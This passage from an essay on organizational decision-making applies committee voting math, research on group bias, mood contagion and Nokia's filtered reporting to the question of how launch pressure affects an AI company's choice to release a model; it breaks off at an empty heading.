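The most alarming entry is for the committee that favors release and faces an obvious danger. In the quiet month, usually no more than one member supports release, and the committee waits. Under pressure, the chance that at least two members support it rises from 10% to 68%, and two are usually enough to win. A company that ships by default could therefore have a long record of sensible decisions about obvious dangers and still make bad ones in a launch week. It could do so even though four out of five committee members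 would have decided correctly on their own.

The equal-probability scheme gives the opposite pattern from majority voting. It almost eliminates the bias in the ambiguous case, but the committee then approves an unsafe release half the time, regardless of the week.

A similar caution applies to majority rule. Under pressure, the committee has a 37% chance of approving the unsafe release in the ambiguous case, compared with 45% for a member deciding alone. A company that cares only about avoiding unsafe releases should prefer the committee to a single member in both weeks, although the committee reacts more to pressure. Pressure reduces the committee's advantage from 22 percentage points to 8. If pressure raises each member's chance of approving above 50%, the committee becomes more likely than a single member to approve the release. For example, when each member has a 65% chance of approving,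 the committee has an 85% chance.

Kerr and colleagues point out that bias can mean a distance from the right answer or a reaction to something irrelevant, and that the same group can be less biased than its members on one definition and more biased on the other. Theoretical arguments for deciding in groups often assume that the members have no systematic bias. Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002), in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, note that modern versions of the jury theorem, a classic argument of this kind, treat each member as an ideal reasoner. Adding members averages out random errors, but not an error that they all make in the same direction.

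All these figures are for a committee whose members are under the same pressure. Suppose instead that only five of the eleven feel it, so that their chance of approving rises to 45% while the other six stay at 30%. The average member's chance rises by only 7 percentage points, but the committee's rises from 8% to 18%. At least one of the six calm members will usually vote to approve, and the five under pressure are now more likely to supply the rest of a majority.

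### One executive or several sign-offs

In the example, a company where a single executive decides approves the unsafe release 30% of the time in the quiet month and 45% in the launch week, but these rates are averages across executives. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares concentrated authority to giving all of one's wealth to one investment manager instead of dividing it among many of the same average ability. The expected return is the same, but the actual return varies more with one manager. Likewise, the bias might be zero in a company with an unusually steady chief executive and twice the average in one with an excitable chief executive.

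A company can also give several people a veto by requiring each of them, say the heads of testing, security and policy, to approve a release separately. If they judge independently, the chance that all three approve the unsafe release is $0.30^3$, or 2.7%, in the quiet month and $0.45^3$, or 9.1%, in the launch week. This rise of 6 points is smaller than the 15-point rise for a single member, so separate approvals reduce the bias by the measure used here. But the chance more than triples, while a single member's rises only by half. A company with many releases to decide on would therefore approve more than three times as many unsafe ones under pressure, though still few.

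Vetoes stop good releases too. Sah and the economist Joseph Stiglitz studied the trade-off in a simple model. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of arranging people who review projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project has to pass one reviewer and then another. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept it, and a project that the first one rejects gets another chance with the second. If each reviewer accepts a given project with probability $p$, then the hierarchy accepts it with probability $p^2$ and the polyarchy with probability $p(2-p)$. The difference is

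$$p(2-p) - p^2 = 2p(1-p),$$

which is positive unless the reviewers are certain. So the polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones, however one defines good and bad.

Whether a hierarchy does more good than harm depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm they do. Suppose that 80 of every 100 proposed releases are safe, and that each reviewer approves 80% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. By the formula, requiring both reviewers to approve instead of either one blocks an extra 32% of the safe releases, or about 26, and an extra 42% of the unsafe ones, or about 8. The stricter rule is therefore better only if the average unsafe release does at least three times as much harm as the average safe one does good.

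Launch pressure changes that calculation. If it raises the reviewers' chance of approving to 90% for safe releases and 45% for unsafe ones, the stricter rule blocks an extra 14 safe releases and 10 unsafe ones. The rule is then worthwhile once the harm from an unsafe release is about one and a half times the benefit of a safe one. A second veto is worth more under pressure, partly because it stops more unsafe releases but mainly because reviewers under pressure reject fewer safe ones.

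Catastrophic misuse would probably be far more than three times as bad as a useful model is good, and a company that takes this possibility seriously will want vetoes in any week. The case for vetoes is less clear for ordinary defects. In an earlier version of their paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions that favor polyarchies were the more plausible ones. They had in mind markets and business projects in general, where missing a good idea can easily cost as much as funding a bad one.

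A company can also raise the share of votes that a committee needs to approve a release. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) treats this required level of consensus as something to optimize, along with the number of reviewers and the cost of their time. In the invented example, requiring eight of the eleven votes gives a 0.4% chance of approving the unsafe release in the quiet month and a 6% chance in the launch week, both lower than with three sign-offs. If each member approves a safe release 80% of the time, the committee approves it 84% of the time, compared with 51% for three sign-offs. However, the committee takes the time of eleven people instead of three.

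A company's rule also has limited effect when other companies can release similar models. Sah and Stiglitz's standard example of a polyarchy is a market, where one firm may accept an idea that another has rejected. AI companies with comparable models are in this position. If three of them each require three independent sign-offs, the chance that at least one ships an unsafe model rises under pressure by 17 points, from 8% to 25%, even though each company's rule dampens its members' bias.

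### When members think alike

The binomial distribution assumes that members form their opinions independently, but colleagues read the same test report, talk to each other and know what the chief executive hopes for. Sah mentions an engineering theorem that shows how to build a completely reliable system out of unreliable parts. He doubts that organizations can make much use of it, because it takes infinitely many parts, and because people communicate imperfectly and can spread their mistakes to each other.

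We can see roughly what this does with a simple assumption. Suppose that half the time the members all adopt one shared opinion, which favors release with the usual probability $p$, and that the other half of the time they judge independently. The committee's chance of approving is then halfway between that of a single member and that of an independent committee:

| | Quiet month | Launch week | Rise |
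|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of eleven, ambiguous case | 19% | 41% | 22 points |
| Majority of eleven, obvious danger | 3% | 11% | 8 points |
| Three sign-offs, ambiguous case | 16% | 27% | 11 points |

In each case the result moves toward that of a single member. For the majority in the ambiguous case, this reduces the bias, as the rise shrinks from 29 points to 22, but the committee also approves the unsafe release more often in both weeks. For the sign-offs, three people who usually agree provide little more protection than one, and an unsafe release in a quiet month is six times as likely as with independent reviewers.

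Pressure may itself make people think more alike, for example because they have less time to look at the evidence separately. Suppose the three reviewers are independent in the quiet month but share one opinion half the time in the launch week. The chance that all three approve the unsafe release then rises by 24 points, from 2.7% to 27%. The sign-offs now amplify a bias that they would have dampened if the reviewers had stayed independent, even though the number of sign-offs and the official rule are the same in both periods.

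The correlation between reviewers' biases can therefore matter more than whether the committee decides by majority or veto. A company could try to measure this correlation by having reviewers write down their opinions before discussing a case, then checking how often they agreed on cases that later turned out to be hard. Agreement alone is weak evidence of shared bias, since good reviewers will also agree about an obvious danger.

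### When pressure changes the procedure

So far the pressure has changed only what the members want, not the social decision scheme. Kerr and colleagues also consider biasing influences that change the scheme. For example, jurors who have seen lurid press coverage of a crime may argue harder for conviction or give in less easily, even when their jury starts with the same split as a jury that hasn't seen the coverage.

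They found some evidence for this in an earlier study by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll. Among evenly split mock juries that had seen unemotional coverage, the only two to reach a verdict acquitted. Among those that had seen emotional coverage, six convicted and four acquitted. The side favoring acquittal seemed to have lost its usual advantage. But the numbers are small, and the difference was only marginally significant.

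In a company, the decision rule itself could change, which is more drastic than a change in the tone of discussion. Suppose the eleven-member committee normally needs eight votes to approve a release, but in the launch week there is no time for a second meeting, and an executive decides alone. The chance of approving the unsafe release rises from 0.4% to 45%. Most of that rise comes from the new rule, not from anyone's feelings. If the executive stayed calm and had the same 30% chance of approving as in March, the company's chance would still rise to 30%.

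So an organization can show a large bias when none of its members has any. The model makes such a case easy to recognize, because a group's decisions can't change unless its members' opinions or its social decision scheme changes. If a company's private ballots look the same in March and June but its decisions differ, something about the procedure has changed.

A decision rule can also make a committee more cautious. A worried board might demand unanimity in the week after a rival's accident. If each member had a 45% chance of voting to approve, an eleven-member committee would then almost never approve anything, even though its members are more willing to approve than they were in the quiet month. We can't tell from the vote whether the person who asked for unanimity was frightened or had learned something from the accident.

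Companies will find it hard to estimate their own schemes precisely. Kerr and colleagues calculate that comparing two conditions with twelve-person juries would take at least 3,120 participants, even on generous assumptions, because a jury can split in many ways and each split needs several groups. A company with a few major launches a year will never have that much data. It can still record who made each decision and whether the written policy named that person or group.

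### Patient and impatient colleagues

A committee can also go back on its plans just because some members are more patient than others, even if it faces no pressure and its members and procedure stay the same.

Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives one period later. Someone with a constant factor of 0.9 values one unit of benefit two periods away at $0.9^2$, or 0.81. Her preferences are consistent over time, so if she prefers a larger benefit in June to a smaller one in May, she will still prefer it when May comes.

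Suppose two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 decide by averaging their values with equal weight. A benefit one period away is worth $(0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70$ to the pair, and a benefit two periods away is worth $(0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53$. So the pair discounts the first period by a factor of 0.70 and the second by $0.53/0.70$, or about 0.76. The pair's factor rises with distance even though each person's is constant. This happens because the impatient member hardly cares about the far future, so the patient one has more influence over plans the further ahead they reach.

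This is enough to make the pair break a promise. Suppose shipping in June is worth 10 to the company, and shipping one quarter later, with better safeguards, is worth 14. In March, one quarter ahead, the pair values the June launch at $0.70 \times 10 = 7$ and the later one at $0.53 \times 14 = 7.42$, so they agree to wait. In June they value launching immediately at 10 and waiting at $0.70 \times 14 = 9.8$, so they ship. To an outsider, they would look just like executives whose resolve weakened as the date approached.

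In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that a group whose members differ at all in patience will be inconsistent over time under any method of combining their values into a single ranking, provided the method respects unanimous preferences and no one member dictates the outcome. When the group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' values, as in the example, the inconsistency is always a bias toward the present. Jackson and Yariv mention company boards as a case, since directors differ in age and in what they have invested.

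Majority voting doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv show that voting leads to cycles unless the choice of plans is severely restricted. In a cycle, the group prefers one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Whoever sets the order of the votes may then decide the outcome. Putting a single executive in charge would restore consistency, but it would also give the company all of that executive's other biases.

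In Jackson and Yariv (2014), *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, participants acted as planners who chose for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners favored the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. About a third acted as if they were adding up the others' payoffs, while the rest also seemed to care about how equally the payoffs were distributed. The experiment shows how one person chooses when she tries to be fair to people who disagree. No committee deliberated, so it is weaker evidence of how much influence an impatient director would have.

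In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal object that the result depends on a hidden assumption. A group is consistent if it sticks to a plan that was best when the group made it. Jackson and Yariv also require the group to judge a delay in June by the same rule it used for a delay in March, and Millner and Heal argue that a group can be consistent if it drops this requirement. In the example, the March plan implicitly gave the patient member 64% of the influence over what happens between June and the next quarter, because her factor of 0.9 is 64% of the total of 1.4. If the pair keep those weights in June, they value the later launch at 10.6 and wait as planned, and they ship only if they go back to equal weights.

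Most committees would naturally go back to equal weights, since each member has one vote in June just as in March. A binding rule would prevent this, but the March weights are not obviously fairer. The impatient member could reasonably complain that a rule written in March gives her less than an equal say over June.

The reversal could easily be mistaken for a hot-state error, because it follows no change in the merits, an incautious drafter would not foresee it, and in August, when the next launch is still far off, the pair will again favor waiting. Asking the two members separately would reveal the difference. In June, the patient member values the later launch at 12.6 and wants to wait, while the impatient member values it at 7 and wants to ship. Each wanted the same thing in March. If neither member's answer has changed, a hot state can't explain the company's reversal.

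## What experiments comparing groups with individuals have found

In the calculations so far, a committee only counts its members' opinions. Members of a real committee also talk before they decide, which can correct a bias or strengthen it. Psychologists and economists have studied this by giving the same problem to individuals and to groups.

### Fifteen biases and no pattern

In 1996, Kerr and colleagues sorted the existing experiments by which of 15 biases each one studied. Groups were less biased than individuals on five biases and more biased on three, and the results were mixed on the other seven. For seven of the 15 biases, only one study had compared groups with individuals. Kerr and colleagues noted that amplification, where groups are more biased than individuals, was the most common result overall, but not common enough to count as a rule. It was probably the most common largely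 because ten of the studies tested mock jurors' reactions to legally irrelevant information, and amplification was the more frequent finding in those studies.

Even for a single bias, experiments have disagreed on whether group discussion strengthens or weakens it. Framing is the tendency to take more risks when options are described as losses than when the same options are described as gains. A company might frame a delay as revenue lost or as safety gained. Neale and colleagues found in 1986 that discussion made people less susceptible to framing, but McGuire and colleagues found in 1987 that it made them more susceptible. The review's table lists a third experiment as showing no effect, but the review's text says that discussion amplified the bias in that experiment.

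Some of the apparent dampening may also come from small samples. Suppose an irrelevant pressure raises the approval rate from 30% to 45%, both for people alone and for groups. With 100 people in each condition, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant by the usual standard. Putting the same people into groups of five leaves only 20 decisions in each condition, so the same difference is only about one standard error and is not significant. The experimenter might well report that individuals were biased and groups were not, although the bias was the same size. In one of the jury studies, the test for individuals had 255 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent observations) and the test for groups had 30.

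The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Earlier reviews concluded that groups do better than their average member, though usually worse than their best one. Those reviews relied mainly on intellective tasks, such as the mathematics problems mentioned earlier, in which the members share a standard for recognizing the right answer. Judgmental tasks, such as deciding how much risk is acceptable, have no such answer. Most experiments on bias fall in between, because probability theory may define a correct answer, but few group members know the theory or would be persuaded by it.

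So the earlier reviews' conclusions could hold for arithmetic but reveal little about bias. But this distinction doesn't explain why two experiments on framing gave opposite results. Kerr and colleagues looked for a simple feature of the tasks that would separate the studies by result and did not find one.

The ambiguous test from the opening section combines both types. A statistician can show her colleagues that a difference between two small groups of volunteers may be due to chance, and they will probably accept it, but she has no similar way to show them how much risk the company should take. Discussion should therefore help more with interpreting the result than with deciding what to do about it.

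Interpreting the result may also be difficult. Bottom and colleagues ran two experiments on how people combine uncertain pieces of evidence. When the probabilities were extreme and some signals were more informative than others, individuals sometimes became less accurate as they received more information. Majority voting combined the members' information well on some problems, but it did not reduce their bias on the hardest ones. A safety committee often faces both conditions, because the catastrophe it worries about is improbable and its tests vary a lot in quality.

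### Student committees that set interest rates

The economist Alan Blinder's time as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve left him with the impression that committees are slow to act. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this in two experiments, each with 20 groups of five, mostly Princeton students. The same people played both alone and in their groups.

In the first experiment, players drew balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At some random point in the first ten draws, its contents changed to 70% of one color. Players had to say which color, and their score was

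$$S = 40 + 60C - L,$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the number of draws between the change and the guess. Guessing before the change also cost a point per draw.

The second experiment put students in charge of a simulated economy for 20 quarters. They set the interest rate and lost a point for every tenth of a percentage point by which unemployment differed from 5% or inflation differed from 2%. A permanent shock hit the economy at a random time, and smaller random disturbances made it hard to detect. To discourage unnecessary changes, students lost 10 points in any quarter in which they changed the interest rate. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) repeated this experiment with 252 students at Berkeley, in groups of four or eight.

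| Experiment | Score alone | Score in a group | Average delay alone | Average delay in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, Princeton | 83.7 | 86.8 | 6.40 draws | 6.60 draws |
| Interest rates, Princeton | 85.3 | 88.3 | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |
| Interest rates, Berkeley | 81.1 | 86.6 | about 3.3 quarters | about 3.3 quarters |

The groups scored higher each time and waited for no more data than individuals did before deciding. They probably took longer by the clock, but nobody recorded this. In the urn experiment, groups named the right color 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals.

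Practice accounts for some of the Berkeley result. Those students played alone, then in a group, then alone again. They averaged 77.4 in the first solo part and about 85 in the second. The groups averaged 86.6, which is 9 points above the first solo average but only about 2 above the second. The effect of deciding together is hard to determine because students may also have learned from each other during the group part. The urn experiment is more convincing because scores rose both times players moved from solo to group play and fell both times they moved back.

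A finding more relevant to a launch is that groups acted just as early as individuals, on average. Blinder and Morgan noticed that students were very eager to decide, even on little evidence. They believed the students guessed too soon, even though the reward for a correct guess was 60 times the penalty for another draw. They could not prove this because the best strategy was too complicated to work out. If they were right, the students shared a bias toward acting early, and working in groups did not reduce it.

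In the Princeton interest-rate game, groups' timing varied less than individuals', with a standard deviation in the delay of 2.75 quarters for groups and 3.50 for people alone. This is roughly what we would expect if discussion works partly like averaging, which removes scattered errors but not shared ones. A group could therefore improve on a single erratic executive but still offer little protection in a week when everyone is in a hurry.

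The Berkeley experiment showed a small sign of dampening. The eight-person groups made about 0.27 fewer interest-rate changes per game than the four-person groups, compared with an average of about 2.25. Blinder and Morgan think this restraint partly explains why the larger groups scored slightly higher, though the difference in scores was of borderline significance.

Their Princeton experiments also compared majority rule with a requirement of unanimity, and the groups did about equally well under both. In the urn experiment, they even decided slightly faster when everyone had to agree. Blinder and Morgan say that a stranger watching could hardly have told which rule was in force. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always fell in line at once. (One group agreed unanimously to decide by majority vote.)

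The previous section assumed that people with vetoes judge separately, but this experiment suggests that they may not. The unanimity rule gave every student a veto, but the discussion left them with little wish to use it. They may have had good reason to give in, since everyone received the same score and the majority was usually right. A company that wants independent vetoes should probably ask for them in writing before the meeting.

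*Are two heads better than one?*, the published version of the Princeton study, reports that simple theories did not fit how the groups decided. The groups did not just follow their average, median or best player. Their conversations affected the decisions in a way that the members' separate scores don't predict, and a social decision scheme based only on how many members favored each option would miss this effect.

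### Better decisions for whom?

Economists have been more optimistic about groups than Kerr and colleagues were. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed mainly laboratory work and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. They say individuals are more subject to biases and cognitive limitations.

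Their title contains an important qualification. Standard game theory usually assumes that players care only about their own payoff. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested second player accepts any amount above zero, so the first player offers very little. People who reject a low offer give up money, perhaps because they are angry or think unfairness should be punished. If a group accepts the same offer, we can't tell from that choice alone whether the group calmed its members' anger or simply cared less about fairness.

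Likewise, a release committee that pursues the company's interest more consistently than its members would alone is not necessarily safer for people outside the company. These findings are encouraging if the members' main weakness in a launch week is panicky misjudgment of what serves the company, but much less so if their private scruples would have stopped the launch.

### Biases that groups kept or enlarged

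One bias that groups enlarged is the sunk cost effect, in which people often continue with a failing project because of money or effort they have already put into it and can't recover. In a 1993 study by Whyte, the only one on this bias in the review by Kerr and colleagues, groups were more influenced by sunk costs than individuals were. A single study doesn't settle much, but if the result holds in companies, giving the release decision to a committee of builders could worsen the problem Saunders described, in which people who have given years to a system can't judge it critically.

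Groups were also more easily taken in than individuals by lawyers' spurious arguments, again in one study. This result counts against the hope that someone in a group will spot a bad argument. Group members can also strengthen support for the argument by repeating it to each other.

A result on the conjunction error fits the earlier arithmetic unusually well. The conjunction error is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. A director makes it if she thinks "a rival will launch first and we will lose customers" is more likely than "we will lose customers". Groups made this error more often than individuals on problems where most individuals made it, and less often on problems where few did. Majority voting would produce the same pattern, because it favors whichever answer is already more popular. So whether a group does better or worse than individuals can depend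 on how hard the question is, which may explain some of the contradictions in the literature.

Groups were also generally more confident than individuals, although the studies reached different conclusions about whether the groups were overconfident. A board told that a committee is sure should ask whether its members were equally sure before they met.

In experiments on foreign-policy decisions, groups were just as susceptible as individuals to several well-known biases, which suggests that groups simply inherit their members' biases. Organizing the groups as hierarchies or as equals did not significantly reduce the bias, and diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones. The experiments may have had too few groups to detect a difference, but they give a company little reason to expect that appointing a leader or varying the membership will remove a bias that everyone shares.

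### What a direct test would look like

None of these results directly shows what a group does in a hot state. Blinder and Morgan let their students think about each decision for as long as they liked. The 15 biases in the 1996 review are mostly errors in handling information, such as ignoring how common something is or overvaluing whatever comes easily to mind. The review's closest case to a hot state is the experiment by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll, in which mock jurors saw emotional press coverage of a crime and deliberation amplified its effect. The coverage may have upset the jurors, but it also gave them something to argue about, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of emotion.

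The Amsterdam snack experiment could easily be adapted to test committees. Employees would meet in groups of five, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, and choose one snack for the whole group to eat the next week. Among individuals who would be full when the snack arrived, being hungry at the time of choosing raised the share of unhealthy choices from 26% to 44%, or 18 percentage points. If each group simply followed its majority, the shares would be 11% and 39%, a shift of about 27 points. A shift near 27 points would suggest that the discussion added nothing to the vote, while one well below 18 would mean that talking to equally hungry colleagues had calmed people's judgment.

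By a rough calculation, such an experiment would need about 300 groups in each condition, or 3,000 people in all, to reliably distinguish a 27-point shift from an 18-point one. This may be more than most laboratories can manage. An experiment could also put only some members of each group in the hot state, which would better resemble a company where the testers are exhausted and the directors are not.

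In the other half of the test, calm groups would predict what they will choose under pressure. Averaging their predictions cannot help if everyone is calm. In the worked example about delaying a release, the delay was worth 7, its downside would feel like 10 under pressure, and the calm drafters predicted it would feel like 6. Five such drafters would still predict 6 on average, and comparing estimates would not change that unless the discussion gave them a reason to revise.

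A group could do better if some of its members were already under that kind of pressure, perhaps from another product's launch. If one of the five is, and correctly predicts 10, the average rises to 6.8, which is slightly too low to warn the drafters that the company will break its plan. With two such members it rises to 7.6, which is enough. But if the five vote on whether the company will keep to its plan, instead of averaging their estimates, the two who are right lose by three votes to two. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the others take the two seriously, but it suggests that a policy team should include people who are under strain and ask for their estimates rather than their votes.

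### From student groups to companies

Blinder and Morgan's students shared a clear goal with the rest of their group and got a score after every game. People who decide on a release disagree about what they want as well as about the facts, and may wait years to learn whether they were right. Blinder and Morgan acknowledge that central bankers may also disagree about objectives, and that their student committees faced only ordinary decisions. They say leadership might matter more in a crisis, such as those of 2007 and 2008. A launch after a bad test result is probably closer to a crisis than to an ordinary quarter.

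Their experiment on leaders shows that a laboratory can create only small differences in rank. In half of the Berkeley groups, the student with the best solo score became the leader, who controlled the mouse, broke ties and earned double points. Working alone, these leaders had scored almost 11 points higher than the rest of their group, yet groups with leaders did no better than groups without them. The members' average ability predicted the group's score better than the leader's ability did.

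The findings suggest that technical skill doesn't automatically give a person influence over a group. If this is true in companies too, the tester who understands the test result best may not affect the decision much, even when the company has given her a formal role in it. Blinder and Morgan themselves call their findings closer to the first word on the subject than the last. The findings don't show that a chief executive makes no difference, because the student leaders could not promote or dismiss anyone, ties were rare, and the session lasted about 90 minutes.

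People in companies also judge each other by status and confidence, which Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, describe as signs people use to decide whose opinion is reliable. Both can mislead. People tend to be overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones, so confidence is a particularly poor guide when a test result is ambiguous. According to the review, discussion helps because members have to argue for their opinions, and a good argument usually persuades people more than confidence alone.

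They add the important condition that discussion has worked well when there was no time pressure. In a launch week, members may have no time to go through each other's reasons, and would then have to defer to whoever is senior and whoever sounds sure. If so, deadlines would harm decisions even among people who feel no fear or excitement, because the committee would lose part of its advantage over an individual. The laboratory results would then overstate how much protection a committee gives when it is most needed. No experiment described here tests this, but researchers could easily do so with the urn game, by giving some groups a minute for each guess and others as long as they want.

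Bang and Frith point out that people who learn about rare events from their own experience tend to underestimate them, while people who learn about them from descriptions tend to overestimate them. A committee with both kinds of people might come closer to the truth than either kind alone, unless its senior members, who have more experience, decide the matter.

Working together repeatedly could improve or worsen a group's decisions. The students in Blinder and Morgan's experiments mostly didn't know each other, so they had no reputations or grudges to consider. Colleagues who have worked together for years know whose warnings have proved justified, which should help them weigh a new one. But they may also be reluctant to contradict whoever writes their next performance review. Even with nothing to lose, the students stopped dissenting almost as soon as a majority formed, so employees with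 careers at stake seem unlikely to hold out longer in general. The exceptions may be people whose job is to object, such as a head of safety whose reputation would suffer more from staying silent than from dissenting.

To study real groups with ranks outside companies, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and his coauthors (2022) assembled a dataset of 2,881 foreign-policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They argue that the advisers' attitudes to the use of force shaped what the country did, even though the president had the final say. If they are right, the biases of the people who brief an executive may affect even decisions that are formally hers alone, and a company whose executive ignores all advice is unusual. But presidents choose their advisers, so a hawkish team may partly reflect a hawkish president. The study also concerns lasting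 attitudes rather than hot states.

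## How fear and deadlines act through a company

The presidents in Kertzer's data depended on what their advisers told them. An executive deciding on a release is in a similar position, because she has seldom run the tests herself. The people who report to her may be exhausted, short of time or worried about their jobs. Blinder and Morgan's students didn't depend on such reports, since everyone in a group saw the same urn or unemployment figures.

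Pressure can therefore affect a release before the people who decide on it have met. Colleagues can catch each other's moods, frightened employees can soften their reports, a threatened company can move decisions to its top managers, and hurried work can create more work. In most of these cases, the person making the decision may be calm.

### Moods that spread between colleagues

People catch moods partly by imitation. They unconsciously copy the facial expressions, posture and tone of voice of those around them, and feedback from their own bodies then makes them feel something similar. They may also judge how they ought to feel from how others are reacting. Both processes depend mostly on seeing and hearing people, so a tense launch team is more likely to affect an executive who sits in its meetings than a director who reads its memo.

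Barsade (2002), in *The Ripple Effect*, tested whether one person can change the mood of a group. She divided 94 business students into 29 groups, each acting as a salary committee with a limited bonus budget. Every student argued for one employee, and the group had half an hour to agree, or nobody would get a bonus. Each group also included a drama student posing as a participant. He always spoke first and gave the same speech word for word, but he acted in one of four moods: cheerful enthusiasm, serene warmth, hostile irritability or depressed sluggishness.

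Observers who could not see the actor on the video rated the students' mood every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 5. Students with a pleasant actor averaged 2.75, and those with an unpleasant one 2.33. The students' ratings of their own mood, on a nine-point scale, rose by 0.41 with a pleasant actor and fell by 0.26 with an unpleasant one. These differences are fairly large relative to the spread of the ratings, at about 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations. But a gap of two thirds of a point on a nine-point scale is mild, and none of the students were close to panic.

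Barsade had expected unpleasant moods to spread more than pleasant ones, and energetic moods more than sluggish ones, but she found neither effect. She suggests that her students may have thought the actor's hostility so out of place that they paid less attention to him. An earlier study of 70 work groups by Bartel and Saavedra did find that colleagues converged more on unpleasant moods, so whether unpleasant moods spread more is still an open question.

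Groups whose mood improved also cooperated more and had less conflict, with correlations of 0.44 and -0.42 across 26 groups. This is weaker evidence than the result on mood, because Barsade assigned the actor's mood at random but could not do the same with cooperation, and getting along well may itself have improved a group's mood. The task had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether cheerful groups made better decisions. Students whose mood improved thought they had performed better, but that may just be part of being in a good mood. Barsade warns that shared euphoria could make a team overconfident, and that one gloomy member could make a team too cautious.

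So contagion could push a release either way, but it will tend to make the members of a committee more alike. The earlier committee of eleven approves an unsafe release 18% of the time when five of its members are under pressure. If the six calm members shift half as far as their colleagues, their individual chance of approving rises from 30% to 37.5%, and the committee's rises from 18% to 27%. Those six have no deadline of their own and may not know why they feel more inclined to approve.

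Moods may also spread from employees to executives. Barsade cites a laboratory experiment with pairs, by Hsee and colleagues, in which people with more power caught their partners' moods more than people with less power did. If companies work the same way, an executive who joins the team for the last week to show support may catch its fears and enter a hot state herself.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it concerns mild moods over a short time. Barsade's students barely knew each other, and only an imaginary bonus was at stake. Field studies of nurses, accountants and professional cricketers found that teammates' moods rise and fall together, even after allowing for shared problems at work or the state of the match. Contagion therefore probably happens in real jobs, but these findings do not show who influenced whom. None of these studies measured whether a mood caught from others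 changes a high-stakes decision.

### What Nokia's managers did not say

Fear can also change what a decision-maker knows without changing how she feels. The most detailed evidence comes from Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, whose share of world smartphone sales fell from about half in 2007 to about a third in 2010. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews about the years 2005 to 2010 with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. The interviews lasted about 80 minutes on average.

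Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had fairly good specifications for it. The chief executive made touch screens a priority and raised them in every executive meeting. Yet Nokia's first high-end phone that relied entirely on a touch screen didn't reach shops until October 2010, a year later than planned.

Vuori and Huy trace much of the trouble to the fact that the two levels of management feared different things:

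| | Top managers | Middle managers |
|---|---|---|
| What they feared | Rivals, investors and missed quarterly targets | Superiors, colleagues in other units, and loss of status or of their jobs |
| What they kept quiet about | How serious the outside threat was | Delays, missing features and poor test results |
| What they came to believe | The new software was nearly ready | Rivals' phones were no better than Nokia's |

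The process began when Nokia's top managers, fearing Apple, demanded more phones, faster. They did not admit that Symbian, the company's operating system, was inferior, because they thought doing so would hurt sales and morale. Middle managers doubted they could meet the schedules but promised to anyway. One saw that a deadline on which a whole product depended was wildly optimistic, but the thought of saying so made his heart race, and he kept quiet. Another recalled a supervisor who had people move the data points on a chart to make it look better. When one unit expected a delay, its managers waited for another unit to admit to one first.

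The top managers therefore believed that the schedules were realistic, saw little reason to change course and kept up the pressure. They also preferred to work with people who made ambitious promises. A software manager who objected had his responsibilities cut, because someone else always said yes. A company that promotes people in this way will get more optimistic reports every year, even if nobody becomes more frightened.

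Managers can reverse a release decision by slightly softening a warning at each level. Suppose testers see a 40% chance that their ambiguous result reflects a real danger, and the executive will delay the release if she hears a figure above 25%. Three managers pass the estimate upward. In a quiet month, each reduces it by a tenth, so the executive hears 29% and delays. In a launch week, each is more nervous and reduces it by a quarter, so she hears 17% and ships. She is equally calm both times and applies the same standard. No manager tells a big lie, and each can believe he has only put the result in perspective. With only one manager passing on the estimate, she would hear 30% in the launch week and delay.

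The executive could correct for this if she knew how much her managers were holding back. But experiments on empathy gaps show that a calm person tends to underestimate other people's fear. One of Nokia's top managers said he could sense that people were nervous around him, but he had not foreseen what this would lead to. Another realized only later that he had been getting filtered reports. The leaders also lacked the technical knowledge to judge for themselves from a prototype how much work remained.

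It is less clear that fear was the reason for the filtering. One middle manager compared reporting a problem to going to the dentist. He knew that waiting would only make things worse for him, but still could not speak up. That fits Loewenstein's account of how strong feelings do harm. Other examples sound more like calculation. Product managers promised early dates because the most attractive promise won resources, and one informant said colleagues openly discussed whether to tell top managers about a problem and saw no point in it. If a company rewards employees for withholding bad news, they can do it calmly, and would do it in quiet months too.

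A sensitive issue can spread bad feeling even without a deadline. In *Toxic Decision Processes*, Maitlis and Ozcelik (2004) studied six decisions that caused widespread negative emotion in an organization. People's actions upset others, whose reactions shaped what happened next. They divide the process into inertia, detonation and containment, which roughly means that the people in charge put off the issue, it blows up, and they try to limit the damage.

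The issues behind these decisions were not urgent, which suggests a drawback to settling hard questions in calm times, when they are also easy to avoid. If a tester raises a doubt in March and everyone avoids it until June, the argument in launch week will look like a product of the deadline, even though three months of avoidance caused much of it. But the researchers chose six decisions that turned toxic, so their study does not show how often people put off a sensitive issue and nothing much happens.

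### How far to trust the Nokia interviews

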